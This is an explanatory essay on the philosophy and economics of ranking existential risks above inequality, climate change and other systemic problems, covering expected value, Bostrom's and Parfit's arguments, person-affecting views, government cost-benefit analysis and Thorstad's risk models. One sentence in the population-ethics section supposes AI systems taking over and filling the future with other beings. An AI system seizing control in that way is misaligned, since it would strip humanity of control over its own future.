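# Ranking existential threats above inequality, climate change and other systemic problems

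## What is being ranked, and by what rule

Some philosophers, charitable funders and AI policy bodies hold that threats that could end humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, should take priority over problems such as inequality and climate change. They argue that humanity will probably survive those problems, despite the great harm they do, but could not recover from extinction. Critics reply that this ranking neglects people who are suffering now.

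Philosophers rank threats by argument and funders by where they put their money, while forecasters supply probabilities that both can use. Health bodies rank threats too. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, for example, drew up a pyramid of them. Governments and AI companies also rank harms, often without saying so, whenever a law or safety policy covers some dangers and leaves out others. Some public statements list threats without ranking them. A 2023 open letter signed by many leading technologists, quoted in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), called extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

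### The threats and their names

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of a totalitarian regime so stable that nobody could ever remove it, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which no humans survive. The usual example is an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, at the time of the last mass extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that some scholars think a few human populations would survive even such an impact.

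A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity may recover. Nuclear war is the usual example. One modelling team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, as smoke dimmed the sun and crops failed for years. Another team predicts much less soot and milder effects. Under either estimate, nuclear war looks unlikely to cause extinction directly.

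Sources define "very large" differently. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) uses the death of 10% of the world's population as a rough reference point. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022) sets the threshold at 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and describes the number as partly arbitrary. The choice of threshold can affect whether the Black Death qualifies. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that it killed between 5 and 14% of the people then alive, which is below the 25% threshold and may or may not reach the 10% one.

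The upper boundary, between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe, is harder to draw because it can't be defined by a number of deaths. It depends on a value judgment about which outcomes are roughly as bad as extinction. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the word "existential" for this reason. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion means and weighs rival definitions, including those based on loss of potential and loss of expected value.

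The ranking places existential threats above systemic problems, which are lasting conditions, such as inequality, that harm many people and weaken societies but are not expected to end humanity by themselves. The term is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", which Kemp and colleagues use for the chance that separate failures cascade until a whole system fails, roughly what happened to the world's banks in 2007 and 2008.

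The idea of an existential risk factor connects the two sides. Such a factor is a condition that raises the total chance of existential catastrophe without directly causing it. Ord's example is war between great powers. He guessed that eliminating the chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the coming century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

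### One problem under several labels

Climate change fits nearly all of these descriptions. In a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice called it "an existential problem of planetary proportions", according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Rules Tackling Climate Crisis is an International Legal Obligation* (2025). Judge Iwasawa Yuji spoke of an "urgent and existential threat", according to UNRIC's *Climate*, a United Nations page on the ruling.

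In ordinary usage, which is looser than technical usage, an island state that could lose its territory faces an existential threat even if humanity survives. Specialists also use the term differently from one another, and *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) notes that existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that his best guess for the chance of existential catastrophe directly from climate change was about 1 in 1,000 over the century. He knew of no mechanism that would plausibly cause one, and his estimate mostly reflects doubt that the models are good enough to rule one out. He also counted climate change as a risk factor, which he put at very roughly 0.1 to 1%, because it strains relations between countries. Kemp and colleagues are more worried, and argue that researchers have left the worst cases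 dangerously underexplored. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf, a critic of the whole ranking, places climate change among the problems that will probably not end humanity, but still considers it urgent. People who expect the same amount of warming can therefore disagree about whether climate change is "existential".

### Three meanings of "ranks above"

Ranking one threat above another can mean that the first would be worse if it happened. This is a ranking by severity, and few would dispute that it puts extinction above a recession. It can also mean that the first threat carries more expected harm, which is its severity weighted by its probability. Or it can mean that the next dollar or hour of work would do more good if spent on the first threat, which is a ranking by marginal good.

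Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up; Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call it a probability-weighted average. Take two threats:

- A 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 lives: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives.
- A certain loss of 5,000 lives: 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 lives.

The unlikely disaster has twice the expected harm, but if its true probability is 0.1%, the expected loss drops to 1,000 lives and the ranking reverses. Long records let us estimate the probability of familiar risks such as car accidents accurately, while estimates for unprecedented risks often rest on somebody's judgement.

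Asteroids rank very differently by severity, expected harm and marginal good. A ten-kilometre asteroid outranks almost everything in severity. It ranks lower in expected harm, since ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give odds of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid even one kilometre wide will hit in the coming century, far below Ord's figure for climate change. The marginal good of a new telescope is also reduced, because astronomers have already worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids larger than a kilometre. Ord complained that people who worry about existential risk tend to think "you're really actually doing it" when they hear that someone works on asteroids, but see a person working to calm tensions between China and America as being in some other line of business. These people are ranking by severity when they mean to rank by expected harm or marginal good.

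In many disputes over existential risk, a funder says that existential threats come first, meaning that the next grant does more good there, and a critic takes this to mean that inequality hardly matters or that every budget should move. Karpf objects to putting existential risk first "to the exclusion of all other types of risk". That would fairly describe some people's views, but the usual argument supports a much weaker claim. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard argument concerns resources at or near the current margin. Even if that argument is right, the next dollar could do more good elsewhere once something like 2% of world economic output went to reducing existential risks from technology.

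Conversely, evidence that a grant to reduce some obscure danger does an unusual amount of good does not show that the danger is a bigger problem than poverty.

### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Many charitable funders and advisers rank problems by marginal good and have a formula for doing so. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and time do the most good. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that version, and its guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to look for areas where an extra year of work has the greatest impact.

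The formula is a product of three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

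Importance is how much better the world would be if the problem were gone. Tractability is how much of the problem more effort would solve. Ageing shows why the product includes tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing, and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think progress would be very hard. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, leaving poorer ones for latecomers.

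Here are two invented problems, a widespread fever and a rare poisoning. In both, a 1% larger budget solves 0.1% of the problem.

| | Fever (invented) | Poisoning (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if solved completely | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Current budget | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Importance: lives saved per 1% solved | 10,000 | 500 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
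| Neglectedness: % more money per extra $1 million | 0.1 | 20 |
| Product: lives saved per extra $1 million | 100 | 1,000 |

The fever is a problem twenty times as large, but the next million dollars would do ten times as much good against the poisoning because so little money goes to it already. If the other two factors stayed the same, this advantage would disappear once the poisoning budget reached $50 million, when an extra million would save 100 lives spent on either problem.

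So the formula can rank a small problem above a large one, but it doesn't automatically rank existential risks above systemic problems. That ranking comes from the numbers people put in, above all for importance. 80,000 Hours takes a view centred on future generations, and its scoring table gives ending extreme poverty the same score as a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction. Ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics scores ten times higher. The organisation calls these exchange rates "extremely uncertain" and sensitive to values, and says that readers with other values can define importance differently. The same formula could then produce the opposite ranking.

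80,000 Hours accounts for probability by using expected value, so a project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as one sure to solve a tenth of it. It accepts that a cautious person might not find these equally good, and treats the rule as an approximation.

One weakness of the method is that it tends to rank narrow problems above broad ones. Malaria will look more pressing than global health, though it is part of global health, and anyone could exploit this by defining a favourite cause to suit. Low spending on a problem also counts in its favour only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. The essay *Against neglectedness* largely accepts the importance ratio but argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. This matters for existential risks because the case for spending the next dollar on them often rests partly on how few people work on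 them.

### Longtermism and the two charges

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill settled on essentially this definition in the post *‘Longtermism’*, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) also use it in *Essays on Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that this is the first priority. Greaves and MacAskill hold that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, largely because so many people may live in the future. People can fear extinction without holding either view, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

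Critics make two main charges against putting existential threats first. One is moral overreach, meaning that the ranking would require too much of living people for the sake of people who may never exist, or that its arguments don't justify the moral authority claimed for it. Karpf argues that a focus on existential risk "serves as cover for ignoring non-existential risks", among which he names wealth inequality, racism and sexism. Greaves and Tarsney, who take the case for longtermism seriously, describe a related worry that if the reasoning implied that 80% of world output should go towards the far future, at massive expense to the present generation, some people would take that as proof that the reasoning was wrong.

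The other charge is mission drift, where an organisation or movement moves away from its original purpose. The familiar complaint is that people who set out to help the poor end up funding work on speculative dangers. Ord fears the opposite. He told 80,000 Hours that once people accept that war, poor education or climate change can be existential risk factors, those who care most about existential risk may do "generic work on things that everyone regards as important anyway", leaving nobody to work on the neglected dangers.

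## The argument from the size of the future

Rankings like the one 80,000 Hours publishes score extinction far above poverty because of the argument that, if humanity survives, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as end the present ones. Philosophers have worked on this argument since the 1980s, and a more modest one, which counts only people alive today, has developed alongside it.

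### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed that most people think the opposite.

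Parfit was counting what the survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could go on to do. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes Parfit's comparison of this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. Counting only deaths would give the opposite answer, because the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and total war only 80 million more.

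Parfit assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they instead lived for a few generations as scattered farmers and then died out, the two wars would have nearly the same outcome.

He seems to have been right about most people's first reaction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. But people's answers depended heavily on what future they had in mind. The figure rose to 50% among those prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

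### Bostrom's arithmetic

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from a different loss, the lives that are never lived because space is settled late. Even on a cautious estimate, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still put safety ahead of faster technological development, because any delay people could cause would last years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

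His 2013 paper makes the same point without leaving Earth. Suppose the planet can support a billion people for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century:

- 1 billion people × 1 billion years = 10¹⁸ years of life
- 10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
- one millionth of one percentage point = 0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸
- 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

A cut in existential risk far too small to measure would be worth as much, in expectation, as saving 100 million people. Bostrom also gives a figure of 10⁵² lives for a future in which minds run on computers. With numbers that large, he writes, one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, which is the strongest form of the ranking.

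This led him to a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it for the part of a person's effort that aims to benefit humanity as a whole, and he granted that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from planning for the worst case. Bostrom notes that a strict worst-case planner would start partying, because some risk of extinction always remains and the planner would have to assume that it will happen.

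To get from 10¹⁶ possible lives to maxipok, one has to accept all of these:

- The future could hold vastly more people than the present (an empirical claim).
- Extinction is permanent, while most other harms fade (empirical).
- People today can lower the risk at a reasonable price (empirical).
- Creating a good life counts for as much as saving one (moral).
- A life counts equally whenever someone lives it (moral).
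- A tiny chance of a vast benefit deserves its full expected value (a claim about rational choice).

Even then, it doesn't follow that strong longtermists should work solely on existential risk, though Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls that conclusion "a natural thought". They could also try to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

### Why inequality and most climate damage rank lower

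Bostrom's calculation does not include inequality. It ranks below extinction because its effects are assumed to fade: societies recover from inequality, or could, but not from extinction. Bostrom plots world population over the last century and points out that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible on the graph. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, and thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why they wouldn't. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to present problems. It argues that if our descendants survive, better technology and political organisation could allow them to end poverty and prevent climate change.

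Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of many actions shrink with time, which they call "washing out". The exceptions involve persistent states, which will probably last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and humanity's survival is a less secure one. If an action shifts the odds between two such states, its expected effects last as long as the states do.

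How inequality ranks depends heavily on how long it lasts, as some invented numbers show. Suppose inequality cuts short 10 million lives a year and humanity takes 200 years to end it. The total is 2 billion lives, which, set against 10¹⁶ future lives, equals a rise in extinction risk of 0.00002 percentage points. Now suppose that inequality never ends and makes every future life a thousandth less valuable. The loss is equivalent to 10¹³ lives, which is 5,000 times the first figure and equals a 0.1-point rise in extinction risk. Bostrom accepts that persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over a long future. A longtermist who thought some hierarchy could last as long as civilisation would have to rank it much higher.

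80,000 Hours supports its optimism with charts showing that people have often reduced poverty and oppression. This is good evidence that such conditions can end, but weaker evidence that they will.

Climate change lasts longer than most political problems. Greaves and MacAskill note that the Stern Review, a British government study, projected that the vast majority of the damage would come after 2100. But even a thousand years of damage is short compared with a billion years of history, so in this argument most climate harm ranks below existential threats, as inequality does. The exception is any increase in the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by warming.

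### Can anyone cut the risk at that price?

Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth 100 million lives, but that matters only if spending can achieve the reduction. Greaves and MacAskill try to estimate what such reductions cost by comparing several kinds of spending with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

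"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of the number of future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, roughly as long as a mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. The middle one, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the whole solar system. The highest is 10²⁴, and the paper holds that any reasonable estimate is at least that large.

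| Expected lives per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates of the future's size, every opportunity saves more lives per dollar than bednets. On the smallest, AI is the only opportunity still open that does, and its figure has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the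 smallest estimate, far fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination unreasonable, but concede that the matter is contentious.

The asteroid rows rest on better evidence, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit and what it costs to look for them. But Greaves and MacAskill still have to assume that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. The argument therefore has a real weakness, because the best-measured opportunity still available depends on a future much larger than a million years on Earth, while the one that wins under every estimate relies on a guess about AI. That guess also dates from 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, so it assumes the problem is very neglected.

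Doubting that humanity will last does little to weaken the argument. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the smallest estimate by 100. The expected number therefore depends mostly on the largest future that anyone takes at all seriously, which is why some critics reject the use of expected value here instead of disputing the population figures. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value but will almost certainly save no one. They regard the worry about relying on such tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, though they think a society spending billions faces much less extreme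 odds.

### Do possible people count?

Bostrom's calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss on the same scale as a death. Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and never existing is not worse for anybody. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ lives that never began would not count as a loss.

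Greaves and MacAskill concede that the long-run case for preventing extinction depends on controversial views in population ethics. Their fallback argument concerns catastrophes that leave a large population in place, such as a dictator using very advanced AI to rule forever, or AI systems taking over and creating vast numbers of other conscious beings. Since somebody will be around to suffer or flourish either way, most person-affecting views can count the difference. This argument supports only part of the ranking. A person who accepted it alone would put permanent tyranny near the top, but would rank asteroids and pandemics by the harm they do to people who exist anyway.

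Refusing to count people who don't exist yet has odd results even in ordinary government decisions. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, written in 2022 or later, gives the example of a government weighing projects that would help kindergarteners in 2028 or floodplain residents in 2042.

But the example counts against only the strictest person-affecting views. Most of those children will exist whatever the government decides, so a more moderate view can include them while still excluding people whose existence depends on the choice.

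Holden Karnofsky writes in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that he has "very mixed feelings" about equating a new life with a death prevented. He would work on the largest risks anyway, because he thinks they are so big and so neglected that much smaller estimates of the future population would still justify it. He is less convinced when the risks are very small. This seems right, because people who think extinction is unlikely depend most on the moral premise. They need enormous numbers of future lives to make up for the low odds.

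The premise that lives count equally whenever they occur is just as important. Suppose each year of delay makes a life count 1% less. An endless stream of lives is then worth about 100 years of that stream. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives shrink to the equivalent of a billion, and the value of reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point falls from 100 million lives to ten. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate would defeat theirs, and they are clearly right if the population estimates assume humanity stays on Earth. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

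Counting each far-future person as a fixed fraction of a living one weakens the argument much less. If that fraction were a thousandth, the same cut in risk would still be worth 100,000 lives. That may be why philosophers who deny that far-future people have an equal claim on us often stay close to longtermism. Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that caring equally about far-future people would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful, but still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future. Giacomo Floris (2026) argues that far-future people have weaker present rights than living people, but that respecting those rights should be a key moral priority. Both positions support doing more for the future without putting it first.

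Finally, someone can accept every number and still deny that we must act on them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is fairly minor. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes override a person's other duties and permissions.

### Counting only people alive today

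In 2003 Bostrom himself estimated the loss from extinction without counting future people. He supposed that extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He judged this loss to be "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk a very important concern but not a dominating one.

Others think that, in practice, present lives alone are enough to justify the priority. Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), argues that talking about the year 30,000 is a poor way to interest people in something that might kill them and everyone they know. With over 7 billion people alive, he values a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse at about 7,000 lives. Saving that many through the best charities costs about $30 million. Alexander suspects that the same money could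 buy a much larger cut in the risk, though he adds that nobody can reliably calculate numbers that small.

Alexander also built a case in which the two arguments give different answers. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options tie at 100 million lives each. Counting future generations as well makes preventing the war overwhelmingly better. He thinks real choices rarely look like this, and admits that he rigged the numbers to get the tie.

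Eli Lifland, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), tested the claim that saving present lives is enough to justify prioritizing existential risks. He estimated the cost per present life saved at roughly $375 for work on AI risk, $1,000 for pandemics and $1,250 for nuclear war, compared with $4,500 for the best global health charities. The figures for existential risks are lower, but Lifland treats all four as roughly equal because they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

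The ranking could go either way, because estimates of the cost of saving a present life by preventing pandemics range from $1,000 to $69 million. One published estimate, presented as conservative, is that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 3% this century, that comes to about $104,000 per life. Lifland reached $1,000 by assuming that each dollar would reduce the risk about a hundred times as much. Greaves and MacAskill use the same $250 billion but put the risk of extinction from a pandemic at about 1 in 22,000. Each present life would then cost about $69 million, leaving aside any smaller pandemics the spending prevented.

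Alexander replied that such calculations leave out too many awkward questions to guide anyone. He said his own view was essentially that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". This is very close to Parfit's judgement, and it suggests that even people who prefer to talk about present lives often have the future in mind.

Leaving future people out can also change which policies look wise. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a person who cares only about existing people has a reason to speed up technology, since it might greatly extend those people's lives. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that people who hear only about what AI could do for the present generation may decide that the benefits outweigh the danger and push for faster development.

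### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley make the most careful version of the present-lives case, using the same cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety. Officials estimate how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, and use this to calculate the value of saving one life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the department's range, about $7 million.

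They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They assume that it would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For the United States alone:

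- 0.1 points × 5/9 of people killed = about 0.055 points less risk of death for each American
- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

The package passes, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. It would still break even if it cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. But their evidence for any of these cuts is mostly judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The pandemic measures have better support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another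 from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the proposed measures would cost less.

If we count everyone in the world, the package would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that values a life at $7 million, but it is twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Even if the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. The best measures within it would cost less, and may well compete with bednets. But the calculation as a whole supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, and gives no reason to put that spending before everything else.

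Shulman and Thornley count this restraint as an advantage. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have grounds to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for projects such as sealed underground colonies, and that voters would vote it out. They also expect the modest policy to achieve nearly as much, because each safeguard leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

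The two policies would still differ slightly. Shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so they matter far more to longtermists. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. A government counting present lives would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist would. It would also spend less on the most expensive precautions against AI and engineered pandemics.

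## What formal models do to the argument

People who put existential threats first often believe that the danger is high. Toby Ord, for example, estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this belief mostly conflicts with putting existential threats first, even though a likely disaster usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. If humanity faces that much danger in every century, its future is probably short, so preventing extinction now saves much less than it would if later centuries were safer.

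### High risk, short future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits his simplest model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

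v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged.

- The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
- Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which together make v/r.
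- The gain is f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whatever r is. A higher r makes the action more likely to matter, but it reduces the value of survival by the same proportion. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% gains half of one century's value, as does halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v.

The result is even worse for the pessimist if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, as one might on the grounds that halving a large risk is harder than halving a small one. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

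Still, even one century holds a lot of value. If it contains ten billion lives, a 1% cut in this century's risk is worth 100 million of them. Thorstad denies only that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and he allows that it could be quite valuable at the current margin. How valuable depends on what the cut costs. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future, work on AI saved 100 lives per $100. If total risk is 20% in every century, that falls to 0.05 lives, only twice what the same money saves through bednets. But their calculation used an AI risk of just 0.1%. If AI accounts for half of the 20%, the figure rises to 5 lives per $100. Existential risk would then still come first, but the size of the distant future would matter little to that ranking, which would rest on the danger being large and cheap to reduce.

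Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical figures. One is to let value grow, since later centuries may hold more people with better lives. Here is the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%:

| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Nth century worth N times the present one | 0.5v | 50v |
| Nth century worth N² times | 4.5v | 49,950v |
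| Nth century worth N³ times | 60.5v | 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk for both optimists and pessimists, but far more for optimists. The last row roughly describes a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, and even there reducing risk is worth only about 60 centuries to a pessimist. Assuming that we can reduce the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut 45 centuries.

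### A dangerous period followed by safety

The argument becomes strong again if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. On this view, those that survive it become much safer.

Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level, s. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains:

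f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is never more than f × v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and this can be enormous. Take a risk of 20% this century, 0.01% in every century afterwards, and a 1% cut now:

- value of a safe future: 0.9999v ÷ 0.0001 = 9,999v
- extra chance of reaching it: 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002
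- gain: 0.002 × 9,999v = about 20v

With a constant 20% risk, the same cut gains 0.01v, so the assumption about later centuries makes the cut 2,000 times as valuable. The result depends heavily on how soon the risk falls and how far.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.3v | 0.01v |
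| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 8.2v | 2.7v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, and a long, happy life ahead if they survive. They should work hard to survive the weekend. If the danger instead lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Someone who gives the best case in the table only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should still value the cut at about 0.21v, or 21 times the constant-risk figure. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils therefore have to be very strong to bring the value down to the simple model's.

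A similar point applies to constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If the two estimates are equally credible, the expected length of the future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same result, and that is much closer to Ng's number than to Stern's. Uncertainty about risk generally favours the longer future.

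### Why would the risk fall?

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Thorstad examines three arguments that it will fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who still lacks virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk enough, which in the example above means by a factor of 2,000. If all countries acted as one, their combined government would care about everyone's survival, whereas each government now cares only about its own citizens'. But many countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. Governments could also become more patient, perhaps by giving future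 generations a formal representative, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument in a 2020 model, where society divides its workers between producing goods, which raises existential risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, they gain less from additional goods and have more to lose by dying. The best division of labour therefore shifts towards safety, and under certain conditions the risk falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar course, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they are rich.

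Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he doubts it applies. The risks that worry pessimists most, from AI and engineered diseases, come more from technology than from consumption. Safety work can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth, and Ord himself thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. This seems the most serious problem, since people who put existential risk first usually complain that the world spends far too little on safety.

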